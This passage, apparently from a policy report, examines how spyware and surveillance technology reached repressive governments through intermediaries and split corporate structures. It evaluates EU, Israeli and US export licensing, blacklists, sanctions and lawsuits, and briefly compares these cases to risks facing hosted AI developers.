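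Agencies in the United Arab Emirates, which later became OpenAI's first foreign partner, probably targeted the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor with spyware from several suppliers. Mansoor spent most of 2011 in prison for insulting the country's rulers. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reports that attackers targeted him with FinFisher that year and with Hacking Team's spyware in 2012. They tried again with Pegasus in 2016. He is now serving a 15-year sentence.

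The 2012 attack on Mansoor used an email attachment called "veryimportant.doc". Marquis-Boire (2012), in *Backdoors are Forever*, matched the spyware to a Hacking Team demonstration copy and found that its control server had briefly used an internet address registered to the Abu Dhabi office of a member of the ruling family. That is strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the state, although the registration does not identify who sent the email. The three suppliers came from Italy, Israel, and either Britain or Germany. If Italy alone had stopped Hacking Team from selling, Mansoor's pursuers would still have had two other suppliers.

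### Sales through intermediaries

Blue Coat Systems, a California company, made equipment that filters and records web traffic. In 2011 an activist group called Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat devices in Syria, where the government was violently suppressing protests. The logs listed websites Syrians had visited and requests the devices had blocked, so the surveillance covered ordinary internet users as well as known dissidents.

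The United States already prohibited almost all exports to Syria without a licence. Blue Coat told the Wall Street Journal that it had shipped the devices to a distributor in Dubai in the belief that they were going to the Iraqi government. The US Commerce Department later concluded that the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, knew they were going to Syria and gave Blue Coat false information about their destination. (It fined Computerlinks $2.8 million.)

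Once installed, the devices automatically sent status messages to Blue Coat over the internet. The company could have used these messages to learn that equipment sold for Iraq was running in Syria, but it said that it did not monitor where they came from. Developers of hosted AI can keep fuller records, but those are also useless if nobody examines them.

Intermediaries have since become a regular part of the spyware trade. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 study by the Washington think tank, divides them into brokers and resellers. Brokers mostly trade components, especially exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Resellers buy the rights to a finished product, may rename it, and often add training and technical support. Either can be independent or belong to the spyware company. In 2017 the Israeli firm Quadream set up its own reseller, InReach Technologies,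 to promote its products outside Israel and, according to the study, to avoid EU export rules.

In 2018 Bangladesh bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, who helped it evade Bangladesh's own ban on trade with Israel. Israel might have known about the sale and approved it, so using an intermediary does not prove that someone deceived the country where the technology was made.

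*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an earlier study in the same series, reports that ten companies in Mexico resold NSO's Pegasus to government buyers. Their contracts appear to have disguised both what the government was buying and who had made it. Researchers learned about these companies from hacked files, documents that later Mexican governments released, and their own tracing of the people involved.

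Intermediaries also raise prices, which can put the best products beyond the reach of poorer agencies. Industry participants told the Atlantic Council that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent to the price of an exploit. Three brokers would raise the price of a $1 million exploit to between $1.33 million and $1.52 million. But the 10 to 15 percent figure comes from anonymous people at private roundtables, and a well-funded interior ministry can afford the higher price.

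### One business in several countries

Intellexa, which makes the spyware Predator, has no clear home state because of how it is organised. Messieh (2024), in *Markets matter*, describes it as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on parts of the group in 2024, it published the roles of several companies, and the Atlantic Council's study of intermediaries adds a reseller in Cyprus:

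| Company | Location | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Developed Predator at first |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Took over Predator's development |
| Thalestris | Ireland | Held the distribution rights and acted as a financial holding company |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resold technology and held assets for the group |
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Developed software and exported surveillance tools |
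| Passitora, formerly WiSpear | Cyprus | Resold surveillance technology |
| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Enabled tens of millions of dollars in transactions |

The engineers could therefore work in one country while a company in another owned the right to sell their software, a third company signed the contract, and a fourth handled the money. An official in any one of these places would see only part of the business. The developers were in North Macedonia, but the sale may have taken place elsewhere. A company in Ireland held the distribution rights, though the software may never have crossed the Irish border.

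In a 2021 deal, Bangladesh obtained surveillance technology from Passitora through an intermediary, Toru Group, which the Atlantic Council describes as a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. A licensing officer who looked only at Passitora's immediate customer would have seen a private company in the Caribbean. To discover the repressive user, the officer would have had to ask about end use, meaning what the final customer does with the product.

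Predator came to public attention in 2021, when researchers found it running alongside Pegasus on the phone of Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician living in exile. They concluded that two different governments were probably responsible. Intellexa owned resellers and infrastructure providers, but for some customers it also hired contractors, who set up training centres, supplied data analysis systems and ran front companies that shipped equipment.

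Intellexa is an elaborate case, but spyware businesses are commonly divided between companies. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) maps 435 companies and people in 42 countries who took part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 of them were vendors. The rest were 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 95 investors and 179 individuals. One large group can account for several holding companies, so these totals don't show what share of vendors have split ownership. They do mean that a regulator who knows a vendor's name has identified only a small part of the business.

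The 2024 map describes name changes, new corporate structures and moves between countries as defining features of the market. Graham and colleagues found that these patterns continued in their update, which covers 561 entities in 46 countries up to 2024. For example, Hacking Team became Memento Labs, and Amesys, a French firm whose executives face charges over surveillance in Libya and Egypt, became Nexa Technologies. Companies in many industries change their names after a takeover or own foreign subsidiaries for tax reasons, so a new name or a foreign subsidiary is weak evidence of evasion. A new name still makes it harder for customers and regulators to check a company's record, because past abuses appear under the old name.

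A developer can gain foreign owners without moving. The number of American investors in the map rose from 11 to 31 in the update, making the United States the largest source of investors. In early 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, an Israeli spyware company now registered as Saito Tech. Candiru had been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2021. The list restricts exports of American technology to named foreign organisations, but it did not stop American companies from investing in Candiru.

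Both editions of the map rely heavily on corporate registers. British and Czech registers record a company's former names and officers, but those in Israel, India, the UAE and the British Virgin Islands reveal little or nothing. The map therefore probably misses many links in the places where companies can hide them most easily. Some of the growth from 435 entities to 561 reflects better research, since only 43 of the 130 additions were founded in 2024.

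### Components and know-how

A firm can contribute to repression without selling a complete surveillance system. While investigating the attack on Mansoor, Marquis-Boire found a related spyware sample that used a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. The French company VUPEN had discovered the flaw and told its customers about it in January 2012, seven months before it became public. The sample dates from May, which is consistent with VUPEN supplying the exploit, but another hacker could have found the flaw independently.

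American companies supplied Chinese policing on a far larger scale. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, government documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that American firms had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over about 25 years. The technology ranged from hard drives and databases to software for tracking people on police blacklists.

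IBM supplied expertise as well as equipment. Classified blueprints show that in 2009 it worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, China's programme to digitise policing. One blueprint included the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule". That August, a month after deadly riots in Xinjiang, IBM cited them in a pamphlet offering Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". IBM told the Associated Press that any such dealings were old, that it had obeyed the law and that it did not know of any current abuse.

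In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program that helps police find connections in large amounts of data, and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell it to Chinese police. IBM says it ended the partnership in 2014 and has no record of i2 reaching Xinjiang's public security bureau. By April 2015 Landasoft was promoting its own software there, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that the platform was "developed based on i2".

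Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police and other records on much of Xinjiang's population. The platform labelled people with descriptions such as "went on pilgrimage" and helped officials choose whom to detain. In one week in 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. IBM could stop supplying i2, but it could not take back what Landasoft, its reseller, had already copied. AI developers face a similar risk when customers use a hosted model's answers to train their own models.

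The investigation concludes that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Its evidence is strongest for IBM, whose staff worked on the design and whose reseller copied its product. The connection is weaker for hard drives and general-purpose databases, because a hospital could buy the same goods. Engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government said foreign software was irreplaceable at the time because of its performance and because existing systems depended on it. But German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold to China, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the American products. An American refusal to sell in the 2000s might well have delayed the system by years, but is less likely to have prevented it.

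The small American share of sales to autocracies in the previous section leaves out American parts inside other countries' products, because Beraja and colleagues attribute each deal to the company that sold the surveillance system. For example, Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the US imposed sanctions. If one of those companies exported such a camera to an autocracy, the deal would count as Chinese.

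In 2018, during the mass detentions, Landasoft also opened short-lived cloud accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Amazon said that Landasoft used its service very little and did not run the Xinjiang software on it, and Microsoft said that the company had signed up through a self-service portal. Neither account seems to have contributed much to the repression. But a company at the centre of a mass detention campaign could open them without needing approval from anyone at the host, and hosted AI with automatic sign-up has the same weakness.

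### What home states could have stopped

Britain had the best opportunity to intervene. Gamma's offer of FinSpy to Egypt was public by March 2011, and the encryption rule already applied to the product. Officials only had to examine FinSpy and require Gamma to apply for a licence, though they might still have granted one. Italy gave Hacking Team a licence covering 46 countries after a warning from Privacy International and intense lobbying from the company. iTnews' *Hacking Team loses open-ended export license* lists Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam among them. Italy withdrew the licence in 2016.

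Italy had less specific law to use when the Ethiopian sales began. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments now coordinate their export control lists, had no category for spyware until 2013. The EU took its own list from Wassenaar. But a 2009 EU regulation already let member states require a licence for an unlisted item on human rights grounds, and Privacy International asked Italy to use this power. Italy might also have applied the encryption rule, as Britain eventually did with FinSpy. To use either rule, officials first needed to know about the sale, and the public evidence about Ethiopia appeared only after the first contracts.

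In the Blue Coat case, the American government had all the legal power it needed but lacked the information. The distributor lied about the destination, and a licensing office cannot easily check where a device goes after it reaches Dubai. Blue Coat could have checked by monitoring the status messages from its own equipment. A rule requiring sellers to do this would have cost little and would probably have exposed the diversion within weeks.

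Companies publicly advertised their sales to Chinese police, and Congress questioned some of the sellers, but the law did not clearly prohibit the sales. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China, but the ban did not account for newer technology or for general-purpose products useful in policing. Congress had two decades to close this gap but did not. Lawyers told the Associated Press that some sales might have broken the spirit of the export rules, and possibly the letter. By contrast, several governments had some legal authority over Intellexa, but none could see the whole group.

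These cases can't show how often customers misuse surveillance tools, because researchers found them by looking for harm. *When Governments Hack Opponents*, by Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, for instance, studied suspicious files and links that attackers had sent to activists, opposition members and non-governmental organisations. Citizen Lab (2013) searched more widely by scanning the internet for FinFisher's control servers. It found them in 36 countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan as well as Bahrain and Ethiopia, though some may have been rented machines serving a customer elsewhere. To calculate a rate of misuse, researchers would need a full list of customers and a record of whom each one targeted, and only the sellers and their customers are likely to have either.

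## Export licences

Export licensing gives a home state its best chance to stop a sale, because officials learn the customer's name before anything leaves the country. Britain and Italy were slow to use this power over sales of FinFisher and Hacking Team spyware. The EU rewrote its rules in 2021, partly to prevent such cases, and now publishes figures on surveillance exports. Israel also requires licences, but its government has often wanted the sales to go ahead.

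### The control list

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), anything on the EU's control list needs an export licence. Suppose a company in an EU country wants to sell an IMSI catcher, which intercepts mobile phone traffic and tracks where phone users go, to the interior ministry of a country outside the EU. The company first has to check whether the device is on the list.

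The EU list implements decisions that governments make in several international groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group that covers surveillance equipment. It is not legally binding, and no member can overrule another's decision to approve a sale. Members add items by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list without waiting for these groups to agree.

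The Libyan government's use of interception tools led to telecom interception systems being added to the list in 2012, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). In 2013 Wassenaar's members added systems for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale, along with an entry for "intrusion software".

The second of these entries covers products that create, deliver or control intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers send each other samples of malicious code to repair the flaws it uses, and a control on the code could have required a licence for each sample sent abroad. A spyware vendor still needs a licence, because it sells the means to deliver and control the spyware along with the spyware itself.

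EU law defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. The guidelines describe six kinds of listed product that can count as such items: telecom interception systems, internet surveillance systems, intrusion tools, software that police use to analyse intercepted communications, tools for breaking encryption, and some phone forensics kits. The IMSI catcher is a telecom interception system, so the company must apply for an export licence.

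### The catch-all clause

Even if a product is not on any list, the company may need a licence under Article 5, the main addition in 2021. Article 5 turned the optional power that Privacy International had asked Italy to use into a common procedure for surveillance technology.

SIPRI describes two ways to trigger the licence requirement. If the national authority tells an exporter that its product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter learns through its own due diligence that the product is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also pass laws requiring a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. Member states also enforce the rules. Under an order in the Irish Statute Book, for example,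 an exporter commits an offence if it exports without a licence after the authority has told it of the possible use.

The exporter's duty to notify is weaker than it sounds, because the guidelines define being "aware" of an intended misuse as having positive knowledge of it. A mere possibility is not enough. Exporters can't remain passive, and the guidelines list warning signs to look for, such as a customer with obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression. But Human Rights Watch points out that the guidelines encourage companies to look for these signs without requiring it. Germany's export office goes somewhat further and warns companies that deliberately looking away may count as awareness. Even so, few interior ministries will tell a supplier that they plan to spy on journalists, and a company that investigates thoroughly may lose the sale because of what it finds.

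Article 5 also covers only products designed mainly for covert surveillance. It excludes cameras that film people in public, although a complete system that combines cameras with AI may qualify. Facial recognition has to be judged case by case, because companies also use it to check identities. Products for network security are generally exempt, and Blue Coat, whose web filters ended up in Syria, could have claimed that exemption. Article 5 would not cover a general-purpose AI model even if its developer knew that a ministry planned to use it to rank dissidents, because the model was not designed mainly for covert surveillance.

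### How officials decide

The company selling the IMSI catcher applies to the authority in its own country, since the EU has no licensing office. For an individual licence, which covers one end user, the company must give full information about the end user, the destination and the end use, and normally has to supply a statement from the customer about what the device is for. A global licence can cover several users in several countries, and officials may ask for end-use statements if they think it appropriate. With a single licence, Italy allowed Hacking Team to export to 46 countries.

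Article 15 obliges the authority to "take into account all relevant considerations", including the intended end use, the risk that someone will divert the product, and the criteria in the EU's 2008 Common Position on arms exports. The Common Position requires states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression, but Article 15 only requires officials to take its criteria into account. For cyber-surveillance items, the regulation's preamble adds that officials "should consider in particular" the risk of repression. An authority that considers the risk and approves the sale anyway has arguably done all that the text requires.

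Officials must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale, meaning practically the same product for the same end user or recipient. If so, they consult that state, which normally has ten working days to reply. They can still approve the sale afterwards, provided that they notify the other governments and explain why. A German refusal therefore doesn't prevent a Bulgarian approval. If the second application goes through an intermediary that conceals the real customer, officials may not even notice that the two sales match. (A member state's objection is binding in one situation, when the goods are located on its territory.)

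An export licence from any EU member state is valid throughout the EU's customs territory, so companies benefit from choosing carefully where to apply. Feldstein and Kot argue that surveillance firms set up in member states known for weak enforcement. NSO established subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, and Intellexa set up in Cyprus, Greece and Malta.

If officials approve the IMSI catcher, the licence generally lasts up to two years. They can suspend or revoke it, and the company must keep its export records for at least five years. But no article of the 2021 regulation requires the company or the authority to check how the ministry uses the device after delivery. The regulation would not clearly have obliged FinFisher to give a licensing office its logs of Bahrain's hacking. If officials revoked the licence after delivery, the ministry would still have the IMSI catcher.

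### The EU's licensing figures

Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They granted 293 licences and refused 13. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The last column divides refusals by all decisions:

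| Year | Licences granted | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The Commission changed its data collection method for 2022, so the 2021 figures may not be comparable with later ones. From 2022 to 2024, refusals fell by about two thirds and licences increased by almost a third.

A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve nearly everything, or that companies don't apply for licences they expect to be refused. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 100 possible sales, 20 of them to abusive agencies. In the strict country, companies expect refusal and abandon 18 of those 20 sales. Officials refuse the other two, or 2.4 percent of the 82 applications. In the lax country, companies apply for all 100 sales and officials refuse two of the 20, for a rate of 2 percent.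 The rates are almost the same, but 18 abusive agencies get the technology from the lax country and none get it from the strict one.

Applications rose from 288 to 320 after 2022, while refusals fell. This is weak evidence that companies had not become more cautious, since caution should have reduced applications too, but growing demand from acceptable customers could have hidden the effect. The refusal count may also miss some failed applications, because there were 14 more applications than decisions in 2024. Some of the 14 were probably still waiting, but companies may have withdrawn others after a warning from officials. If companies withdrew all 14 for that reason, the share of applications that failed would be about 8 percent.

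Surveillance items seem to get more scrutiny than other dual-use items. In 2024 member states refused 487 exports of other items and issued about 20,700 licences for them, not counting the general authorisations that companies can use without an individual decision. The refusal rate for these items was about 2 percent, roughly half the rate for surveillance items.

The totals also don't show how many spyware exports governments refused. Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for telecom interception systems and only 18 were for intrusion software. The Commission doesn't break down the 13 refusals by product, so governments could have refused as many as 13 of the 18 applications for intrusion software, or approved all of them.

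### Why the figures are so hard to use

Article 26 requires the Commission to publish an annual report with dedicated information on cyber-surveillance items, including the number of licence applications "by item", the issuing member state, the destinations and the decisions. Human Rights Watch reads this to mean that the public should be able to find out which technologies each member state exported and to which countries. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the law expected journalists and campaigners to use the information to spot dangerous sales.

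In January 2024 the Commission issued guidelines under which member states report the product, destination and outcome of licence applications separately. Each state fills in one sheet for applications by type of product, another for applications by destination, and two more for total approvals and total refusals. The Commission publishes figures for the EU as a whole. A reader can learn that someone applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export something to Azerbaijan, but not whether these were the same application or whether it was approved.

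The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies exported such items when it wrote the guidelines, so publishing more detail might reveal who they were or breach commercial confidentiality. The regulation's preamble gives this argument some support, since it allows for confidentiality where publication could help suppliers outside the EU to undercut a refusal. If Germany announced that it had refused a licence to sell interception equipment to a certain government, a competitor elsewhere would know where to find a customer. This is a reason to keep refusals confidential, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see approvals. In a small country with a single exporter, the company's wish for privacy conflicts directly with the purpose of the reporting rule.

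Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests for the missing details to all 27 member states. Seven provided the data they had reported to the Commission: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Authorities in six other countries and two Belgian regions said they had nothing to report. France did not answer, and the rest refused, including Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain. The study therefore has no data from the EU's largest exporters.

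Some of the reasons for refusing to release the data were weak. Governments cited trade secrets and national security, yet the sheets that other governments released contained only totals and two-letter country codes. The Netherlands refused even though a ministry had published a version of its data online. During the appeals, the Dutch and Slovenian authorities asked the Commission how to respond and then copied its suggested wording almost exactly.

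### Azerbaijan, Rwanda and India

Bulgaria's data were unusually informative because they covered approvals rather than applications. They show that one or more companies exported intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Researchers had already documented that Azerbaijani authorities used such tools against journalists and civil society. Bulgaria's other destinations between 2020 and 2023 included Mexico, Morocco, Uganda, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, where the activist Ahmed Mansoor was already in prison.

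Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, has a licence to export from Bulgaria until 2028. But the data do not include exporters' names, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence in them that Circles supplied Azerbaijan. Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry would not discuss the Azerbaijani sales, citing commercial secrecy.

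According to Poland's data, its companies applied to export only one type of surveillance product in 2023, telecom interception systems, and officials refused no applications. Rwanda was among the destinations, so a Polish company must have received permission to sell it an interception system. Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch. The Polish ministry said that several agencies had examined whether Rwanda might use the goods to violate human rights and that "no such risk was identified".

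Poland's answer is more revealing than Bulgaria's because it suggests that officials followed the procedure. They considered human rights, as the regulation requires, and concluded that there was no risk in a country whose government, according to Human Rights Watch, pursues its critics at home and abroad. They may have had a good reason, since the data do not identify the end user and many phone networks need interception equipment for ordinary police work. Nobody outside the government can check whether they did. Neither example proves that anyone misused the exported equipment.

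Swedish exports of phone forensics kits may not appear in the surveillance figures. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes kits that can get past passcodes and, according to commercial trade data, has exported them to India every year since 2023. Sweden reported no applications or approvals for cyber-surveillance items in 2023. Its export authority, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, explained that forensic tools are not cyber-surveillance items unless specially designed for covert surveillance. It also said that it leaves some information out of its returns to the Commission for secrecy reasons.

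The exception has some logic, because people usually know when the police have taken their phone, whereas spyware works only if its target doesn't know about it. A forensics kit may also need an ordinary dual-use licence. But an open search of a journalist's phone can expose sources as fully as a covert one. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products, so the case shows a gap in the controls rather than a known abuse.

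When Human Rights Watch asked about the exports, the Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). That is correct in law, so the Commission, which collects the data, has no power over the decisions. The national offices that have this power publish little about their decisions.

The regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole system and report its findings between September 2026 and September 2028. In June, the Commission announced in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) that it had launched the evaluation and would open a public consultation in the first half of July. Human Rights Watch wants companies to be required to publish their due diligence, and governments to report each application, including the exporter, end user, value and reasons for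 the decision. It also asks national authorities to withhold licences when they find warning signs. Withholding licences would affect sales most directly, because the other changes only help people discover bad decisions.

### Israel's use of licences

Israel is an example of a licensing state that has its own reasons to want a sale. It uses Wassenaar's lists in its own controls but is not a member. Under its Defense Export Control Law of 2007, a company selling surveillance tools to a foreign security agency generally needs the defence ministry's permission twice, first to market the product and then to export it. The law lists the purposes of control as national security, foreign relations, international obligations and other vital interests of the state, and does not name human rights.

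NSO needed Israeli export licences to sell Pegasus to foreign governments, so its most notorious customers generally had Israel's approval. *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon*, by Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti (New York Times Magazine, January 2022), describes how Israeli leaders used the licences in diplomacy. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu let the United Arab Emirates buy Pegasus in 2013 to repair relations after Israeli agents killed a Hamas official in Dubai. Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after they obtained the spyware. The timing doesn't prove an exchange, because governments change their votes for many reasons, but the reporters also found that access to Pegasus helped Israel win Arab support against Iran.

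Their account of Saudi Arabia is the most detailed. When the Saudi licence expired in 2020, the defence ministry declined to renew it because of Saudi abuses. NSO could no longer maintain the system, which began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Netanyahu, who told the ministry to solve the problem. An NSO compliance officer at first refused to reconnect the Saudis without a signed licence, but relented after learning that the order came from the prime minister. A courier delivered the permit the next morning. The story depends heavily on unnamed officials. If it is accurate, both the ministry and a company employee tried to apply the rules, and the head of an elected government overruled them.

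Israel could be strict when its own interests required it. According to the same article, it made NSO design Pegasus so that foreign customers could not use it against American phone numbers. Bergman and Mazzetti reported in March 2022 that Israel had also refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, and had stopped Estonia from using it against Russian numbers, because it feared Russia's reaction. These restrictions suggest that a home state can control a spyware company's customers, and even their choice of targets, long after a sale. Israel used that control to protect its relations with the United States and Russia, but did much less to protect Emirati activists or Mexican journalists.

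In 2020 a Tel Aviv court rejected a petition, supported by Amnesty International, to revoke NSO's export licence. The judge found that the petitioners had not proved that NSO's technology was used in an attempt to hack an Amnesty employee, and expressed confidence in the defence ministry's review. Feldstein and Kot concluded in 2023 that Israel still gave human rights too little weight in its licensing.

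Foreign pressure may have achieved more. In November 2021, about three weeks after the United States put NSO on its Entity List, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico were among those removed. The remaining countries were mostly Western democracies. India reportedly stayed on the list, despite evidence that Pegasus had been used against Indian journalists and opposition politicians.

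The next month the ministry also tightened the declaration that foreign buyers must sign. Buyers now had to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, which the ministry defined as crimes punishable by at least six years in prison. Criticism of a government did not qualify. The declaration gives Israel a clear reason to cut off a customer who breaks it, but only if someone discovers the breach. Israel does not publish its individual licensing decisions, so outsiders can't check how consistently it has followed the shorter list or the new declaration.

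### The American rule on intrusion software

The United States took much longer than the EU to adopt Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software. Its first proposal, in 2015, alarmed security researchers and technology companies, who feared they would need licences to report flaws to colleagues abroad. In 2017, American officials obtained exemptions at Wassenaar for disclosing flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The final rule took effect in March 2022.

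American export rules allow companies to export many cybersecurity tools without an individual licence, unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Spyware is meant for such use, so an American vendor would need a licence for almost any foreign customer, including the police of a friendly democracy. The test is easier to apply than Article 5 of the EU regulation, because the exporter doesn't have to predict whether the hacking will amount to repression. The American rules also count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, whereas the EU's guidelines call for positive knowledge.

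## Blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits

Export licensing can stop a sale only if the exporting state is willing to refuse the licence. Israel let NSO sell Pegasus for years, and the heaviest pressure on the company came from the United States, which did not control Israeli licences but could make it hard for NSO to do business. Governments, technology companies and victims have used blacklists, financial sanctions, visa bans and lawsuits against surveillance firms. One firm promised to leave dozens of countries as a result, while another kept selling spyware.

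### What each penalty takes away

Once the US Commerce Department puts a foreign company on its Entity List, anyone who wants to send the company American hardware, software or technical data needs a licence, even when sending them from a third country. According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), NSO and its Israeli rival Candiru face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse licences by default. But people can still buy a listed company's products, lend it money or own its shares.

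Treasury sanctions close most of those gaps. They freeze the target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target or invest in it. Foreign banks often drop sanctioned customers too, because they need access to dollars.

In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and that it could extend the ban to their close relatives. It applied the policy to 13 people that April without naming them. A ban may matter to an executive who wants to visit American investors, but the company loses nothing directly.

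The 2023 executive order removes the US government as a customer for some commercial spyware. President Biden barred federal agencies from operational use of products that threaten American security or that foreign governments have abused. The order binds only the US government, which also decides which products it covers. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American arm of Paragon, an Israeli spyware company. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and ICE resumed it in August 2025 under President Trump.

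A civil suit can bring damages and a court order to stop. It also forces the company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a criminal case, prosecutors can search offices, freeze accounts and seek prison sentences for managers.

### Sandvine leaves Egypt

Sandvine, a Canadian company, makes equipment that phone and internet providers use to manage traffic. Governments can use it to block websites or redirect one person's browser to a malicious page. In 2020 Sandvine cancelled a deal in Belarus after Bloomberg reported that the authorities had used its equipment to block much of the internet during protests over a disputed election.

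Sandvine kept its business in Egypt. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported attempts to put Predator, Intellexa's spyware, on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. The attackers redirected his browser from inside the Egyptian phone network, and Citizen Lab linked the redirection to Sandvine's product.

The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024, citing censorship, mass web monitoring and the targeting of activists in Egypt. In September, under new owners and managers, Sandvine promised to work only in democracies. It said it had already left 32 countries and would leave 24 more, including Egypt by the end of March 2025. The department removed it from the list in October.

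Sandvine changed its conduct more clearly than any other company subject to these penalties. Its equipment relied on American components and its customers needed years of support, so losing that supply endangered its contracts in every country at once. Sandvine could also keep selling lawful traffic management to network operators in democracies, whereas NSO and Intellexa sell little except surveillance tools.

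But the removal came five months before the Egyptian deadline. The department could have listed Sandvine again if the company broke its promise, but the department gave up most of its bargaining power before Sandvine had finished withdrawing. Leaving a country also does not disable the equipment already there, although it becomes less useful without updates.

### NSO after the listing

The United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021. According to the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, the blacklisting reportedly posed "a serious financial threat". NSO restructured in 2023. It had been valued at about $1 billion when its founders and a private equity firm bought it in 2019. In October 2025 an American group, reportedly led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, took control with an investment that NSO put at tens of millions of dollars.

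The listing was not the only cause of this decline. NSO also had heavy debts, and within weeks of the American decision Israel cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools. Israel may have made that cut in response to the listing, in which case much of the listing's effect came through a change in Israeli policy.

There is less evidence that NSO's customers behaved better. In 2022 Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus to hack the iPhones of human rights workers in Mexico through newly discovered flaws, so NSO could still develop its product without normal access to American goods. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which eleven organisations filed in support of WhatsApp, cites a March 2025 Amnesty International investigation into Pegasus attacks on journalists in Serbia. Outsiders don't know how many customers NSO has dropped or how many targets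 its customers chose each year, so they can't work out whether abuse fell.

NSO has put much of its effort into getting off the list. It spent $1.5 million on American lobbying in 2022 alone. The Intercept (2024) found that NSO later aimed its lobbying of Congress almost entirely at Republicans. In November 2025 NSO announced that David Friedman would become its chairman. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) notes that Friedman was Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel.

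Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, says in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* that to be removed from the blacklist, a company has to show that it has changed a great deal since it was listed. She regards NSO's new chairman and transparency report as "window dressing". The lobbying had not worked by June 2026, when The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted.

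### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to attack about 1,400 users with Pegasus. It argued that NSO had broken American and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, so it did not have to prove that anyone had suffered repression. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) describes what followed.

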